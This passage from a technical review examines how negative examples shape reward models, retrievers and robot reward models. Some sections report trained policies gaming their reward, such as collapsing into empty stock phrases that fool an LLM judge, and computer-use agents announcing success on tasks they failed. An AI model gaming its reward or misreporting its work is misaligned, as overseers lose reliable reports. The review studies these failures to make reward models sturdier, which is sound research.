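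Easy pairs still accounted for 22.8 of the 31.6 points of improvement on the hard test. These pairs weren't random, though, because the rejected statement still takes a position on the same issue, so an encoder can't reject it for being about a different subject. Training on rejected statements about unrelated issues would presumably have helped less.

Training on easy pairs also made the encoder slightly worse on real ratings and votes, but this may be because Blair and colleagues had chosen the training settings for hard pairs. In a separate run with similar easy pairs and settings chosen for them, accuracy was 67.0 per cent on the real data and 59.3 per cent on the hard test. The matching run with fully hard pairs reached 68.6 and 80.0 per cent.

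They also tested whether adding random negatives to a hard one helps. For each opinion in a batch of 16, they kept the hard rejected statement, added the chosen statements of the other 15 opinions as further negatives, and trained with InfoNCE instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Accuracy on the real data was 68.6 per cent with the extra negatives and 68.7 without them. The change of loss could have hidden a small effect, but the 15 random negatives clearly added little to the single hard one.

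Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, included truly unrelated answers. They trained a policy, Mathstral-7b-it, on school math problems with several rounds of DPO. The chosen answer was always correct, and the rejected one came from one of four sources, listed here from easiest to hardest:

1. a random answer to an unrelated prompt
2. an answer to a related prompt
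3. a wrong answer to the same prompt, sampled at high temperature
4. a wrong answer to the same prompt, sampled at a lower temperature

The harder the negatives were, the better the final policy was. In a further test on general instructions, lowering the temperature helped at first, but at very low temperatures the answers became too similar to one another and the results got worse.

The order agrees with the argument from gradient weights, but a policy also benefits from training on its own mistakes for another reason. DPO makes rejected answers less probable, so training on a frequent mistake reduces how often the policy makes it. Making a random recipe less probable as an answer to a math problem doesn't help in this way, because the policy would almost never have written it. A reward model doesn't write answers, so it gains from seeing a policy's frequent mistakes only if it later scores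 answers that contain similar ones.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested Likra, a model that combines two language models. The first is either pretrained or trained on correct answers, and the second is trained on wrong ones. Likra scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the first than under the second. This is close to log p(y|x) − log q(y|x), the score that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss when the negatives come from q. Hamdan and Yuret could therefore change q directly by training the second model on different wrong answers.

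Likra worked best when its second model learned from plausible but incorrect answers. When that model learned from answers unrelated to the questions, Likra still reached 70 per cent on ARC's science questions and beat a model trained only on correct answers. The unrelated answers came from HellaSwag, a collection of possible endings to descriptions of everyday scenes. A model trained on them probably learns how likely a piece of text is regardless of the question, and subtracting that likelihood removes some of the advantage of common phrases. Random pairs teach a reward model roughly the same correction through the term −log p(y). The correction evidently helped somewhat on multiple-choice questions, even though all the options were on topic.

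## When hard negatives mislead, and how much randomness to keep

Take the prompt "Name a month with 30 days", with "April" as the chosen answer. To find hard negatives, a developer scores a pool of other answers with the current reward model and marks the highest-scoring ones as rejected. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Candidate | Score | Is it a bad answer? |
|---|---|---|
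| "June" | 4.1 | no |
| "September" | 4.0 | no |
| "November" | 3.9 | no |
| "May" | 2.7 | yes, May has 31 days |
| "Lima" | −5.0 | yes |

Three of the four hardest candidates are false negatives, and a better reward model would only rank them at the top more consistently. A random draw from a large pool would rarely include any of them.

### Mining finds good answers too

Let f be the share of the pool that would suit the prompt. The developer keeps only candidates above some score, which a share u of the good answers and a share v of the bad answers reach. Then

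```
share of false negatives among those kept  =  f·u / ( f·u + (1 − f)·v )
```

With f = 0.01, random draws contain 1 per cent false negatives. If half of the good answers pass the cut, mining gives

| Bad answers that pass the cut | False negatives among those kept |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 91% |

As the reward model improves, fewer bad answers score high enough to be mined as negatives, but good answers still do. A developer who mines again with each new version of the model therefore gets harder negatives, but a larger share of them are good answers mislabeled as bad.

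The best measurements come from document search. The annotators of MS MARCO, the web search collection, labelled only a few passages per query, so many relevant passages have no label. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) that 70 per cent of the unlabelled passages at the top of the search results are relevant. *RocketQA* also measures how much training on such passages as negatives lowers the search score, which is again the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage in the top ten.

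| Negatives in training | Top-ten score |
|---|---|
| random, from one processor's batch | 0.324 |
| random, from all processors' batches | 0.333 |
| hard, unfiltered | 0.260 |
| hard, filtered | 0.364 |

Qu and colleagues found that unfiltered hard negatives did much worse than random ones, and that filtered hard negatives did better than both. Their filter was a second, slower model that read the query and the passage together. They kept a passage as a negative only if this model scored its relevance below 0.1. They checked a sample of the filter's labels by hand and found more than 90 per cent correct.

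*Condenser* (2021), a paper on pretraining for search models, reports the opposite result. Hard negatives mined with the Condenser model improved training without any filter, even when the model being trained was an ordinary BERT. The paper conjectures that a better search model mines better negatives. It also estimates that filtering takes thousands of times as much computation as mining. So unfiltered hard negatives don't always do harm, though a developer can hardly know in advance whether they will.

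All of this is an analogy for reward models, where the harm may take a different form. If a reward model learns to score "April" above "June", best-of-N selection loses nothing, because either answer is acceptable. But since both answers are on topic and correct, those features cancel in the margin, and the model can learn to separate the answers only by features such as length and wording. Such a pair also keeps its gradient weight, because the model has difficulty separating the two answers.

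If "June" beats "April" in other pairs as often as it loses, the updates mostly cancel. *ARHN* (2026), a paper on relabelling hard negatives for search, describes such conflicting gradients as a source of unstable training. But if the chosen answers are usually longer, the updates add up, and the model learns from the false negatives to prefer longer answers.

Label smoothing limits the damage without finding the wrong labels. The developer treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

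```
loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m),    lowest at  m = log( (1 − ε) / ε )
```

With label smoothing of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises for larger margins. Wischounig and colleagues report that label smoothing has worked for search models. In a reward model, it would also shrink the margins of random pairs, whose labels are nearly always right, so it would make more sense to use a larger ε for mined pairs than for random ones.

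Preference pairs can also be too hard even when they are labelled correctly. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks pairs by validation loss, the loss on pairs held out from training, and reports that the hardest ones make the trained policy worse. The paper attributes this to the pairs exceeding the model's capacity, and says larger models can benefit from harder examples. Its method, Selective DPO, drops the hardest pairs before training. This work is closer to reward modelling than search is, because it uses preference pairs, but it trains a policy rather than a reward model.

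### When the style gives away the label

Instead of mining hard negatives, a developer can ask a language model to write near misses. The labels should then be more reliable, but the rejected answers come from a different source than the chosen ones.

Image captioning provides an early example of misleading hard negatives. In several benchmarks, a model had to pick an image's true caption over an edited version, such as one that swapped two words to turn "a man riding a horse" into "a horse riding a man". Models that never saw the image could solve many of these items because the edited captions were odd or ungrammatical. *SugarCrepe* (2023) replaced them with more natural ones. In a comparison of 100 captions with one element replaced, a human rater found the new version more sensible in 29 cases and the old one in 11, with 60 ties.

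A reward model can learn from the same clue in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for document search in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*. They trained a search model built on Qwen3-0.6B with about 10,000 queries per dataset, changing only the negatives and, in the last row below, the loss. The first score, NDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the ranking. The second is the share of relevant documents in the top ten. Both scores are out of 100 and averaged over four benchmarks.

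| Negatives for each query | NDCG@10 | Found in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 62.8 | 72.7 |
| 15 mined with BM25 | 64.7 | 71.7 |
| generated only, from a simple prompt | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| generated only, each breaking one requirement | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated from a simple prompt | 63.1 | 70.3 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated, with both remedies | 66.6 | 74.1 |

Training on generated negatives alone ruined the search model, probably because the score at the optimum of the loss measures what distinguishes the chosen texts from the negatives. Here that was mainly whether a language model had written them. A model that gave every real document the same high score would fit the training data, but it would be useless for search because all the documents in the search collection are real.

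Mixing even three generated negatives with fifteen mined ones produced a lower average score than using mined negatives alone. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.5 points on a Chinese version of MS MARCO to a loss of 3.6 points on TriviaQA.

Zhang and colleagues also looked directly for features that set the generated negatives apart. They used an existing encoder to turn the texts into lists of numbers, then grouped similar ones. About 24 per cent of the generated negatives fell into groups that contained only generated negatives, while no group contained only mined negatives. The isolated texts were often vague background passages. The more useful generated texts more often got a specific fact wrong, such as a name or a date.

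During training, the model soon learned to reject the generated texts. At first each had slightly more gradient weight than a mined negative, but by the end it had only about 0.5 per cent as much. Zhang and colleagues argue that the generated texts continued to do harm after that, because the measured size of their gradients rose to 1.42 times that of the mined ones. That is hard to reconcile with the weights. In this loss, a negative's gradient is its weight multiplied by the gradient of its similarity to the query, so the second factor would have to be about 300 times as large for generated texts as for mined ones. Another run in the same paper gave a ratio of 0.58. The model may instead have learned the shortcut early, while the generated texts still had plenty of weight. Search quality fell whichever explanation is right.

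Their own method, CausalNeg, has two remedies. In the first, the language model lists what a document must contain to answer the query, then writes a document in the style of the real collection that fails on exactly one of these points. This cut the share of isolated texts from 24 to 3 per cent. The second is a penalty that keeps the similarity scores of the generated texts spread out, so that the score alone doesn't reveal the source. On TriviaQA, NDCG@10 was 56.8 with mined negatives only, 57.6 with the first remedy, 57.1 with the second and 59.0 with both.

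The multimodal reward model trained on human-written chosen captions and model-written rejected ones failed in a similar way. In the altered-instruction method of Wang and colleagues, the same author writes both answers, which removes authorship as a clue. Crome reduces this clue by using rewritten texts as chosen answers in some pairs and as rejected answers in others.

Mismatched negatives avoid the problem if each answer is chosen as often as it is rejected. Developers can give near misses the same balance by also using "28 days" as the chosen answer to a question about ordinary years. As a test, they can train a small model on the answers without the prompts. If it picks the chosen answer much more than half the time, something in the text reveals the label. That clue may be legitimate, such as an arithmetic mistake, but there shouldn't be one in answers like "28 days" and "29 days".

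### Answers with nothing in them

Training only on near misses also leaves the score of an obviously bad answer largely to chance. In the earlier score a·5T + b·C, near misses never raise a, the weight on topic, so "Lima" and "28 days" would both score 0 under the leap-year prompt. Any small preference for proper nouns would then put "Lima" ahead. Real networks transfer some of what they learn to easier cases, as ALBERT's sentence-order model did, but a developer can't rely on that transfer.

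Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more harmful, because the policy may find them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a gap they found when a training run collapsed. Their reward came from a language model that judged whether the policy's reply to a question was correct, given a reference answer. The judge kept accepting the policy's replies even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one.

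They then tested twelve judges on ten replies with no content, such as a blank, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these replies 66 per cent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51 per cent of the time. GPT-4o accepted 10 per cent and Claude 4 less than 1 per cent.

One of the judges was a 7B reward model that other researchers had trained for this task on 160,000 labelled replies. A policy had generated those replies, so the wrong ones were realistic mistakes. The model rejected nearly all empty replies to the many-subject questions, but on a second dataset it accepted a blank reply 11.5 per cent of the time.

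To repair this, Zhao and colleagues drew 20,000 examples from the same training data, had GPT-4o-mini answer the questions step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually restates the task. They labelled all of these sentences as incorrect, made sure that none matched the ten test replies, and trained the same base model on the combined 180,000 examples. Acceptance of the blank reply on the second dataset fell from 11.5 to 0.1 per cent, and acceptance of one punctuation mark fell from 11.0 to 2.9 per cent. A 32B version still accepted some punctuation marks about 5 per cent of the time.

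If the extra negatives made the 7B model reject more good answers, the effect didn't show up in its agreement with other judges. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91 with GPT-4o and 0.90 with people. The model trained without the extra negatives also had a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o.

This evidence concerns reward models directly, although these models output a verdict instead of a score and don't train on the Bradley–Terry loss. It supports adding easy negatives but not mismatched ones in particular. A truncated answer is on topic and contains no false statement, so the model has to detect that the solution is missing. Training on a recipe given in reply to a math problem wouldn't teach it to do that. Developers probably need a few examples of each obvious failure they want the reward model to catch, including empty, cut-off and off-topic answers.

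Changing the reward is an alternative to adding negatives. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another policy that collapsed into placeholder-like answers, in less than one pass through 100,000 examples. The researchers fixed this by giving the correctness of the final answer more weight than the other criteria.

With a separate loss for each pair, a small share of easy pairs has little effect on the gradient once the model has learned them. Suppose 10 per cent of the pairs are random and have reached a margin of 5, while the near misses have a gradient weight of 0.42. The random pairs then supply about 0.2 per cent of the total weight. If the model gets worse at rejecting irrelevant answers, their margins shrink and their weight rises again. Random pairs still take as much computing time as any others.

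### Counting hard negatives is not enough

*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) varies the mix of hard and random negatives. A language model writes a short profile of a user from past activity. A second, frozen language model matches the profile to that user's later activity and distinguishes both from other users' profiles and activity. The first model gets a higher reward when the match is better. The other users are in effect mismatched negatives, and the hard ones are those with the most similar histories.

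| Hard negatives out of 8 | Author attribution, accuracy | Topic tagging, accuracy | Rating prediction, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9% | 89.4% | 0.226 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 89.5% | 0.221 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 89.9% | 0.214 |
| 6 | 79.9% | 89.8% | 0.215 |

Using four hard negatives instead of two helped slightly on every task, but using six didn't help further. The purely random mix did best on author attribution. The first row isn't a perfect baseline, because the runs with hard negatives also used less typical items from the user's own history as positives. Most of the differences are also small. Ju and colleagues think six didn't help further because of how they found hard negatives, since two users with similar histories aren't necessarily hard to tell apart. The experiment doesn't train a reward model, so it is only an analogy.

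Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, trained a model to find posts that a member would engage with. The easy negatives were other members' posts from the same batch, and the hard ones were posts that the member had seen and ignored. Compared with easy negatives alone, adding one hard negative per member raised the share of the right posts in the top ten by 2.0 per cent, and adding two raised it by 3.6 per cent. The live system used two, and the researchers were still looking for ways to add more without hurting the results. False negatives could be part of the difficulty, because an ignored post may well have interested the member on another day.

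With 8 processors and 4 examples on each, every LinkedIn member had roughly 31 easy negatives beside the two hard ones. In RocketQA, each query had 4 hard negatives and about 4,000 random ones. These ratios look very different from the four in eight of the user-profile experiments, but the number of negatives says little about their influence. If the 4 hard negatives have a margin of 1 and 4,000 random ones have a margin of 10, then with separate losses the hard ones supply

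```
4 × 0.269 / ( 4 × 0.269 + 4,000 × 0.000045 )  ≈  0.86
```

or 86 per cent of the gradient weight. This also means that a developer can't dilute wrongly labelled hard negatives by adding easy random ones. RocketQA's unfiltered run did badly despite its thousands of random negatives.

Reward-model developers have used fixed shares too. In the final recipe for the multimodal reward model, 15 per cent of the negatives came from other images, and Zhao and colleagues' truncated answers made up 11 per cent of their training data. Neither experiment shows which share is best, and a share that works for one set of hard negatives may be wrong for another.

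### Schedules and filters

A developer can start with easy pairs and move on to harder ones instead of fixing a ratio. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) does this for reward models. Its easy pairs contain one answer that a language model was instructed to make good and one that it was instructed to make bad. Pairs of intermediate difficulty combine an instructed answer with an ordinary one. The hardest pairs are two ordinary samples from the same model for the same prompt, which a judge then ranks. The paper calls these "random pairs", but both answers were written for the prompt, so neither is mismatched.

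The Bradley–Terry loss already shifts its weight to harder pairs, so an explicit easy-to-hard schedule mainly saves computing time on easy pairs later in training. But a long easy stage can teach the model to rely on word overlap, which the hard pairs then have to undo, and a final stage without any easy pairs could make the model forget them. Keeping a few random pairs throughout would reduce the risk of forgetting.

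Search developers go further and update the hard negatives as the model improves. Wischounig and colleagues estimate that mining once before training adds about a third to the original training time, and that mining repeatedly triples it.

Filters choose pairs by the current model's error. RRM's filter, which has been tested on reward models, removes pairs that the model already gets right with confidence. Selective DPO removes the pairs with the highest error. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes SimANS, a search method that avoids both extremes by sampling negatives ranked close to the right document. According to the survey, these negatives are more informative and less likely to be false negatives.

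For a reward model, the two limits would divide the pairs roughly as follows. The 0.8 cutoff comes from RRM, and the 0.2 cutoff is only its symmetric counterpart.

| Model's probability for the labelled order | What the group mostly contains | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | random negatives and easy mistakes | keep a small sample |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | near misses and close calls | keep |
| below 0.2 | wrong labels and the model's worst errors | check before using |

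The last group is difficult because a filter based on the model's own error can't tell wrongly labelled pairs from pairs that could correct the model. If a reward model strongly prefers long answers, for example, it will be confidently wrong about pairs in which a short answer beats a long one. Dropping every pair it gets confidently wrong would therefore preserve its preference for length.

RocketQA used a second model to check its negatives, and a language-model judge could do the same for reward models. At the prices Fan and colleagues used, checking 100,000 suspect pairs would cost around $230. But the judge may share the reward model's preference for long answers, so a person should still read a sample of the pairs it rejects.

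## Mismatched instructions in reward models for robots and images

A reward model for robots takes an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and a video of a robot, and scores how far the robot got. The instruction serves as the prompt and the video as the answer. Most available videos are demonstrations in which the robot completes the task. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many laboratories, holds about a million of them from 22 kinds of robot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) took training data from this collection and gave every original video the top score.

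A reward model trained only on videos of successes could give every video the highest score and never be wrong on its training data. Filming failures on purpose would fix this, but it takes people and robot time. A developer can instead pair the cup video with the instruction "open the drawer", which turns a success at one task into a failure at another without any new filming.

### From a video and an instruction to a target score

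Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, built a reward model this way. They used about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks, along with some 356,000 videos from Open X-Embodiment. The model reads the instruction and the frames so far, and predicts progress on a scale from 0 to 1. For a ten-frame video of a robot putting a cup in the sink, the training targets look like this:

| Video | Instruction | Target after each frame |
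|---|---|---|
| the cup video | "put the cup in the sink" | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0 |
| a robot opening a drawer | "put the cup in the sink" | 0 throughout |
| the cup video up to frame 6, then three frames in reverse | "put the cup in the sink" | 0.1 up to 0.6, then 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |

The second row is the mismatched negative. The third row, which Zhang and colleagues call rewinding, imitates a robot that picks up the cup and then drops it.

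The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the target, so a mismatched pair sets an absolute score of 0 instead of only ranking one answer below another. Let v be the video so far, z the instruction and s the share of the video that has elapsed. Leaving rewinding aside, the best score R follows from the first two rows:

```
expected loss  =  p(v,z) · (R − s)²  +  p(v)·p(z) · R²

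lowest at   R  =  s · p(v,z) / ( p(v,z) + p(v)·p(z) )  =  s · σ( log ρ )

where       ρ  =  p(v,z) / ( p(v)·p(z) )
```

The term log ρ is the pointwise mutual information between video and instruction, the same quantity that a text reward model learns from mismatched pairs. The optimal score is therefore the elapsed time multiplied by the probability that the video and the instruction belong together. Neither factor measures whether the robot did the task. If a robot knocks the cup over and then moves its arm aimlessly around the sink until the video ends, the footage fits the instruction and the time has passed, so both factors could be high. Demonstrations contain no such footage, so its score depends on how the network generalises. Rewinding helps because it gives the model examples in which the score should fall while the instruction still fits.

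Zhang and colleagues also guarded against the model using elapsed time as a shortcut. If they had marked every frame with its position, the model could have inferred progress from that position, so they marked only the first frame.

ReWiND tested its reward model on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data, scoring every video under every instruction. The model separated matching pairs from mismatched ones more clearly than earlier reward models did. The test is similar to the training on mismatched pairs, since every wrong instruction belongs to another task. It doesn't measure whether the model can tell a completed task from a failed attempt.

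ReWiND still depends on a person for that decision. While the robot practises a new task, a human supervisor signals each success, and the robot gets a bonus. Zhang and colleagues considered treating any score above a fixed threshold as a success, but the range of scores varied too much between unseen tasks.

### Progress between two frames

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLAC, a reward model that compares two video frames and predicts how much of the remaining work the robot did between them. For frames taken 4 and 7 seconds into a ten-second video, the target is 3/6, or 0.5. The same frames in reverse order get a negative target. If fewer than about 1 per cent of the pixels differ, the target is 0 because the robot has stalled.

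Zhai and colleagues also give 5 per cent of VLAC's training pairs an instruction from another video, again with a target of 0. This penalises the model much less for ignoring the instruction than ReWiND's loss does. ReWiND's loss includes a mismatched video for each matched one, so a model that ignored the instruction could do no better than predict half the true progress everywhere. In VLAC, such a model would be wrong on only one pair in twenty. Five per cent may still be enough, because VLAC starts from a pretrained vision-language model that can already recognise objects and read instructions.

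One result suggests that VLAC uses the instruction. RoboNet, a robot dataset, has no written instructions, and VLAC's predictions on its videos showed no measurable relation to frame order. When Zhai and colleagues supplied an example video of the task, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered much of the order. But the predictions of a version trained without one large collection of human videos were weakly related to frame order even without an example, so the swapped instructions may not explain the difference.

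VLAC also separates successful from failed attempts in RoboFAC, a dataset with both. The score measures how well the predicted progress follows the order of the frames when the video runs forwards and backwards, with 1 as a perfect match. Given an example of the task, VLAC scored 0.89 on successful videos and 0.44 on failed ones. The robot in the failed videos is working on the right task with the right objects, so VLAC probably learned this distinction more from the reversed and stalled pairs than from the swapped instructions.

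With VLAC supplying the reward, robots went from about 30 to about 90 per cent success on four real tasks within 200 practice episodes. No experiment in the main part of the paper removes only the swapped instructions. Removing the progress training altogether lowers the robot's success rate from 75 to 16 per cent, but this removes every kind of training pair at once.

### What the objects in view give away

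If the cup video shows no drawer on the table, a reward model can reject "open the drawer" from the first frame, regardless of what the robot does. This is the topic shortcut from text reward models, with objects in place of topics.

How often the shortcut works depends on where the instruction comes from. In RoboReward's training set, about 8 per cent of the examples are videos from Berkeley's Bridge dataset. If a Bridge video were paired with an instruction drawn at random from the whole set, the instruction would come from another dataset more than nine times in ten, and it would often name something that isn't in the Bridge kitchen.

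Drawing mismatched instructions only from the same dataset can cause the opposite problem. In one of the University of Tokyo's datasets, the robot always picks up a white plate and puts it on a red one. Every swap within that dataset is a false negative, because the swapped-in instruction still describes what the robot did.

Random instruction swaps should be most useful in datasets where the same scene is used for many tasks. In the University of Freiburg's recordings, a robot stacks blocks, opens drawers, moves sliding doors and presses buttons that turn on lights, apparently in much the same setting. To reject "open the drawer" for a video of block stacking, the model has to detect which object moved. But swapping instructions between successful videos wouldn't teach it whether a half-open drawer counts as open.

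### Instructions that the video just misses

Lee and colleagues replaced the random draw with instructions written for each video. They call this counterfactual relabelling. The video stays the same, and language models produce new instructions that it fulfils only partly or not at all:

1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
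2. It plans four ways in which the video could fall short, for scores from 1 (no success) to 4 (nearly complete). The original instruction keeps its score of 5.
3. Qwen3, a smaller model, writes one instruction for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set, and the pipeline starts again if the scores don't fit.

For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" would count as no success, while "place pepper in the shelf" would count as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper.

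The rules for the new instructions are designed to block the object shortcut. An instruction may name only things visible in the video, and it must not describe something that was already true at the start. For scores of 3 and 4, it must also keep the original target object, so the score has to depend on where the pepper ended up.

The reward model could still infer the label from writing style, because people wrote the original instructions and Qwen3 wrote the new ones. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by having Qwen3 correct the spelling and grammar of the originals and write the new instructions in the same style.

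They also create examples of partial success by cutting videos off before the end and keeping the same instruction. GPT-5 mini checks the score. A clipped video shows the right robot, objects and task, and lacks only the result.

### What the ablation measures

RoboReward's training data also include about 7,300 real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on new tasks. These attempts include ordinary failures, but they all use one type of robot. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data. The table gives the average distance between predicted and correct scores on the five-point scale, so lower is better. The first row is the language model before reward training.

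| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| the same, plus new instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| the same, plus new instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without constructed failures left the model much worse on the whole benchmark than it was at the start, probably because every failure in the second row's data comes from RoboArena's type of robot. Videos from almost every other robot always have a score of 5, so the model can learn to give full marks whenever it sees a different robot, unless constructed failures break that link.

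The new instructions alone only brought the error back to about the untrained level. The error fell below that level when the clipped videos were added. No run used clipped videos without the new instructions, so the new instructions might contribute more or less when combined with the videos than they do alone. No run used randomly drawn instructions either, so it is unclear whether the resource-intensive pipeline is worth using.

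Training on constructed failures made almost no difference to the error on RoboArena's real failures, which was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. This is hard to see in the benchmark average because it weights 23 datasets equally, so RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test videos but only 1/23 of the average. Most of the other test videos are demonstrations with rewritten instructions and clipped endings. A human annotator checked each of their labels, so they should be right, but the model was trained on the same kinds of failure.

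One explanation is that a successful demonstration looks competent whatever instruction accompanies it. The robot approaches an object, grasps it firmly and moves it to the intended place. Real policies fumble, miss the handle or stop with the object in mid-air. Lee and colleagues show failures of this kind to which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, gave 5 out of 5. In one, the robot missed a drawer handle to one side and left the drawer shut. In another, it held a toy monkey above a towel without putting it down. In both cases the objects and the general movement match the instruction.

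The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward was nonetheless useful for training a real robot on two tasks. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| a person | 75% | 90% |

The gap between the two models on the monkey task is too large to be mostly chance, even with only twenty trials. But the result reflects the whole training set, including RoboArena's human scores, so it doesn't show how much the constructed failures contributed.

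### Failures that look finished

Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing also need reward models. For these, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collects real failures instead of constructing them. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted about 800 instructions on websites, phones and desktop computers. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by a blocked website, a network fault or a frozen program. These runs would have been trivial to recognise as failures and are poor evidence of the agent's ability.

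Three people judged each remaining run, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The benchmark contains 1,019 runs, of which 57 per cent failed. Creating negatives by swapping instructions avoids this labelling, which took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final set.

Sun and colleagues then tested 27 vision-language models as judges of these runs. The most common serious error was accepting a false success, in which the agent announces that it has finished but has failed. The judges did this far more often than they rejected a real success. On 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed, the average judge was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, and the best was right less than 70 per cent of the time.

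The judges also relied more on the agent's written account of its actions than on the screenshots. Training on swapped instructions would probably reinforce this. If an agent reports that it saved a spreadsheet, and a developer pairs the run with an instruction to book a train, a judge can reject the pair by comparing the two texts, without looking at the screenshots. In a false success, the account matches the instruction, and only the screenshots show that the spreadsheet was never saved.

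Some shortcuts remain even with real failures. Failed runs in OSReward are markedly longer than successful ones, so a judge trained on similar data could learn to score long runs lower. Sun and colleagues built a separate collection of about 100,000 judged runs without new human labels. They used it to train two open reward models in two stages, the second of which targets false successes.

### Choosing an answer without looking at the picture

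A vision-language model can do well on preference pairs while ignoring the picture. For example, a photo might show a table with a cup on it, with the question "What is on the table?" The chosen answer is "A cup", and the rejected one is "A cup, a vase and two apples". If invented objects usually make the rejected answers longer, the model can reduce its loss by preferring short answers, without checking whether the photo shows a vase.

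In *PerPO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this "image-unconditional reward hacking". It closely resembles prompt-blindness in text reward models, except that the model may rely heavily on the question and ignore only the picture. *PerPO* cites mDPO (2024) as an earlier attempt to stop preference training from relying too much on the text.

A developer can force the model to use the picture by keeping the question and answer and changing the image, much as wrong captions forced image discriminators to read the text:

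```
loss = −log σ( r(right image, question, answer) − r(wrong image, question, answer) )
```

A model that ignores the image gives the right and wrong images the same score, so its loss stays at 0.69. The choice of wrong image determines what the model has to look for. If the wrong image is a random photo of a beach, the model only has to notice that there is no table, but if it is a cropped version of the right photo, the model has to notice that the cup is missing.

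If cropping leaves the cup in the picture, "A cup" is still correct and the pair is a false negative. The model can also learn to detect odd framing instead of missing objects if cropped photos are always the rejected image. To prevent this, a developer should also use cropped photos as the correct image for questions about what they still show.

Despite these problems, the caption experiment in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* favours close negatives over random ones.

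PerPO keeps the image the same and compares different answers about it. For each instruction to locate an object, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers from the model itself and ranked them by how well the predicted box overlapped the correct one. The rejected answers are therefore the model's own mistakes. A box is a few coordinates, so length and tone can't reveal which answer is better. The correct coordinates also change from image to image, so there is little to learn from the text alone.

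Training with PerPO raised the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a vision-language model, from 49.3 to 59.6 per cent on RefCOCOg, a test of locating objects. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst sampled answers reached 55.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues then evaluated the trained models with and without the image. Having the image improved the PerPO model's performance more than the DPO model's, which they take as evidence that PerPO depends more on visual information.

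This test is less conclusive than it seems. Neither model can locate an object in a picture it hasn't seen, so both should do badly without the image. Whichever model locates objects better will show the larger gain from the image, even if DPO hadn't taught the other one to ignore pictures. Swapping or cropping the image would be a better test, because the model would have to change its answer to match the new image.

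Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the effect to ranking a whole list of answers instead of a single pair. Their own results with fewer samples cast some doubt on this. With only two answers per instruction, there is one pair to rank, its weight is 1, and PerPO's loss is the same as DPO's. Yet PerPO led DPO by 3.3 points on RefCOCOg in that setting, compared with 4.3 points when both methods had 20 answers to draw on. Most of its lead must therefore come from another difference between the two training runs.
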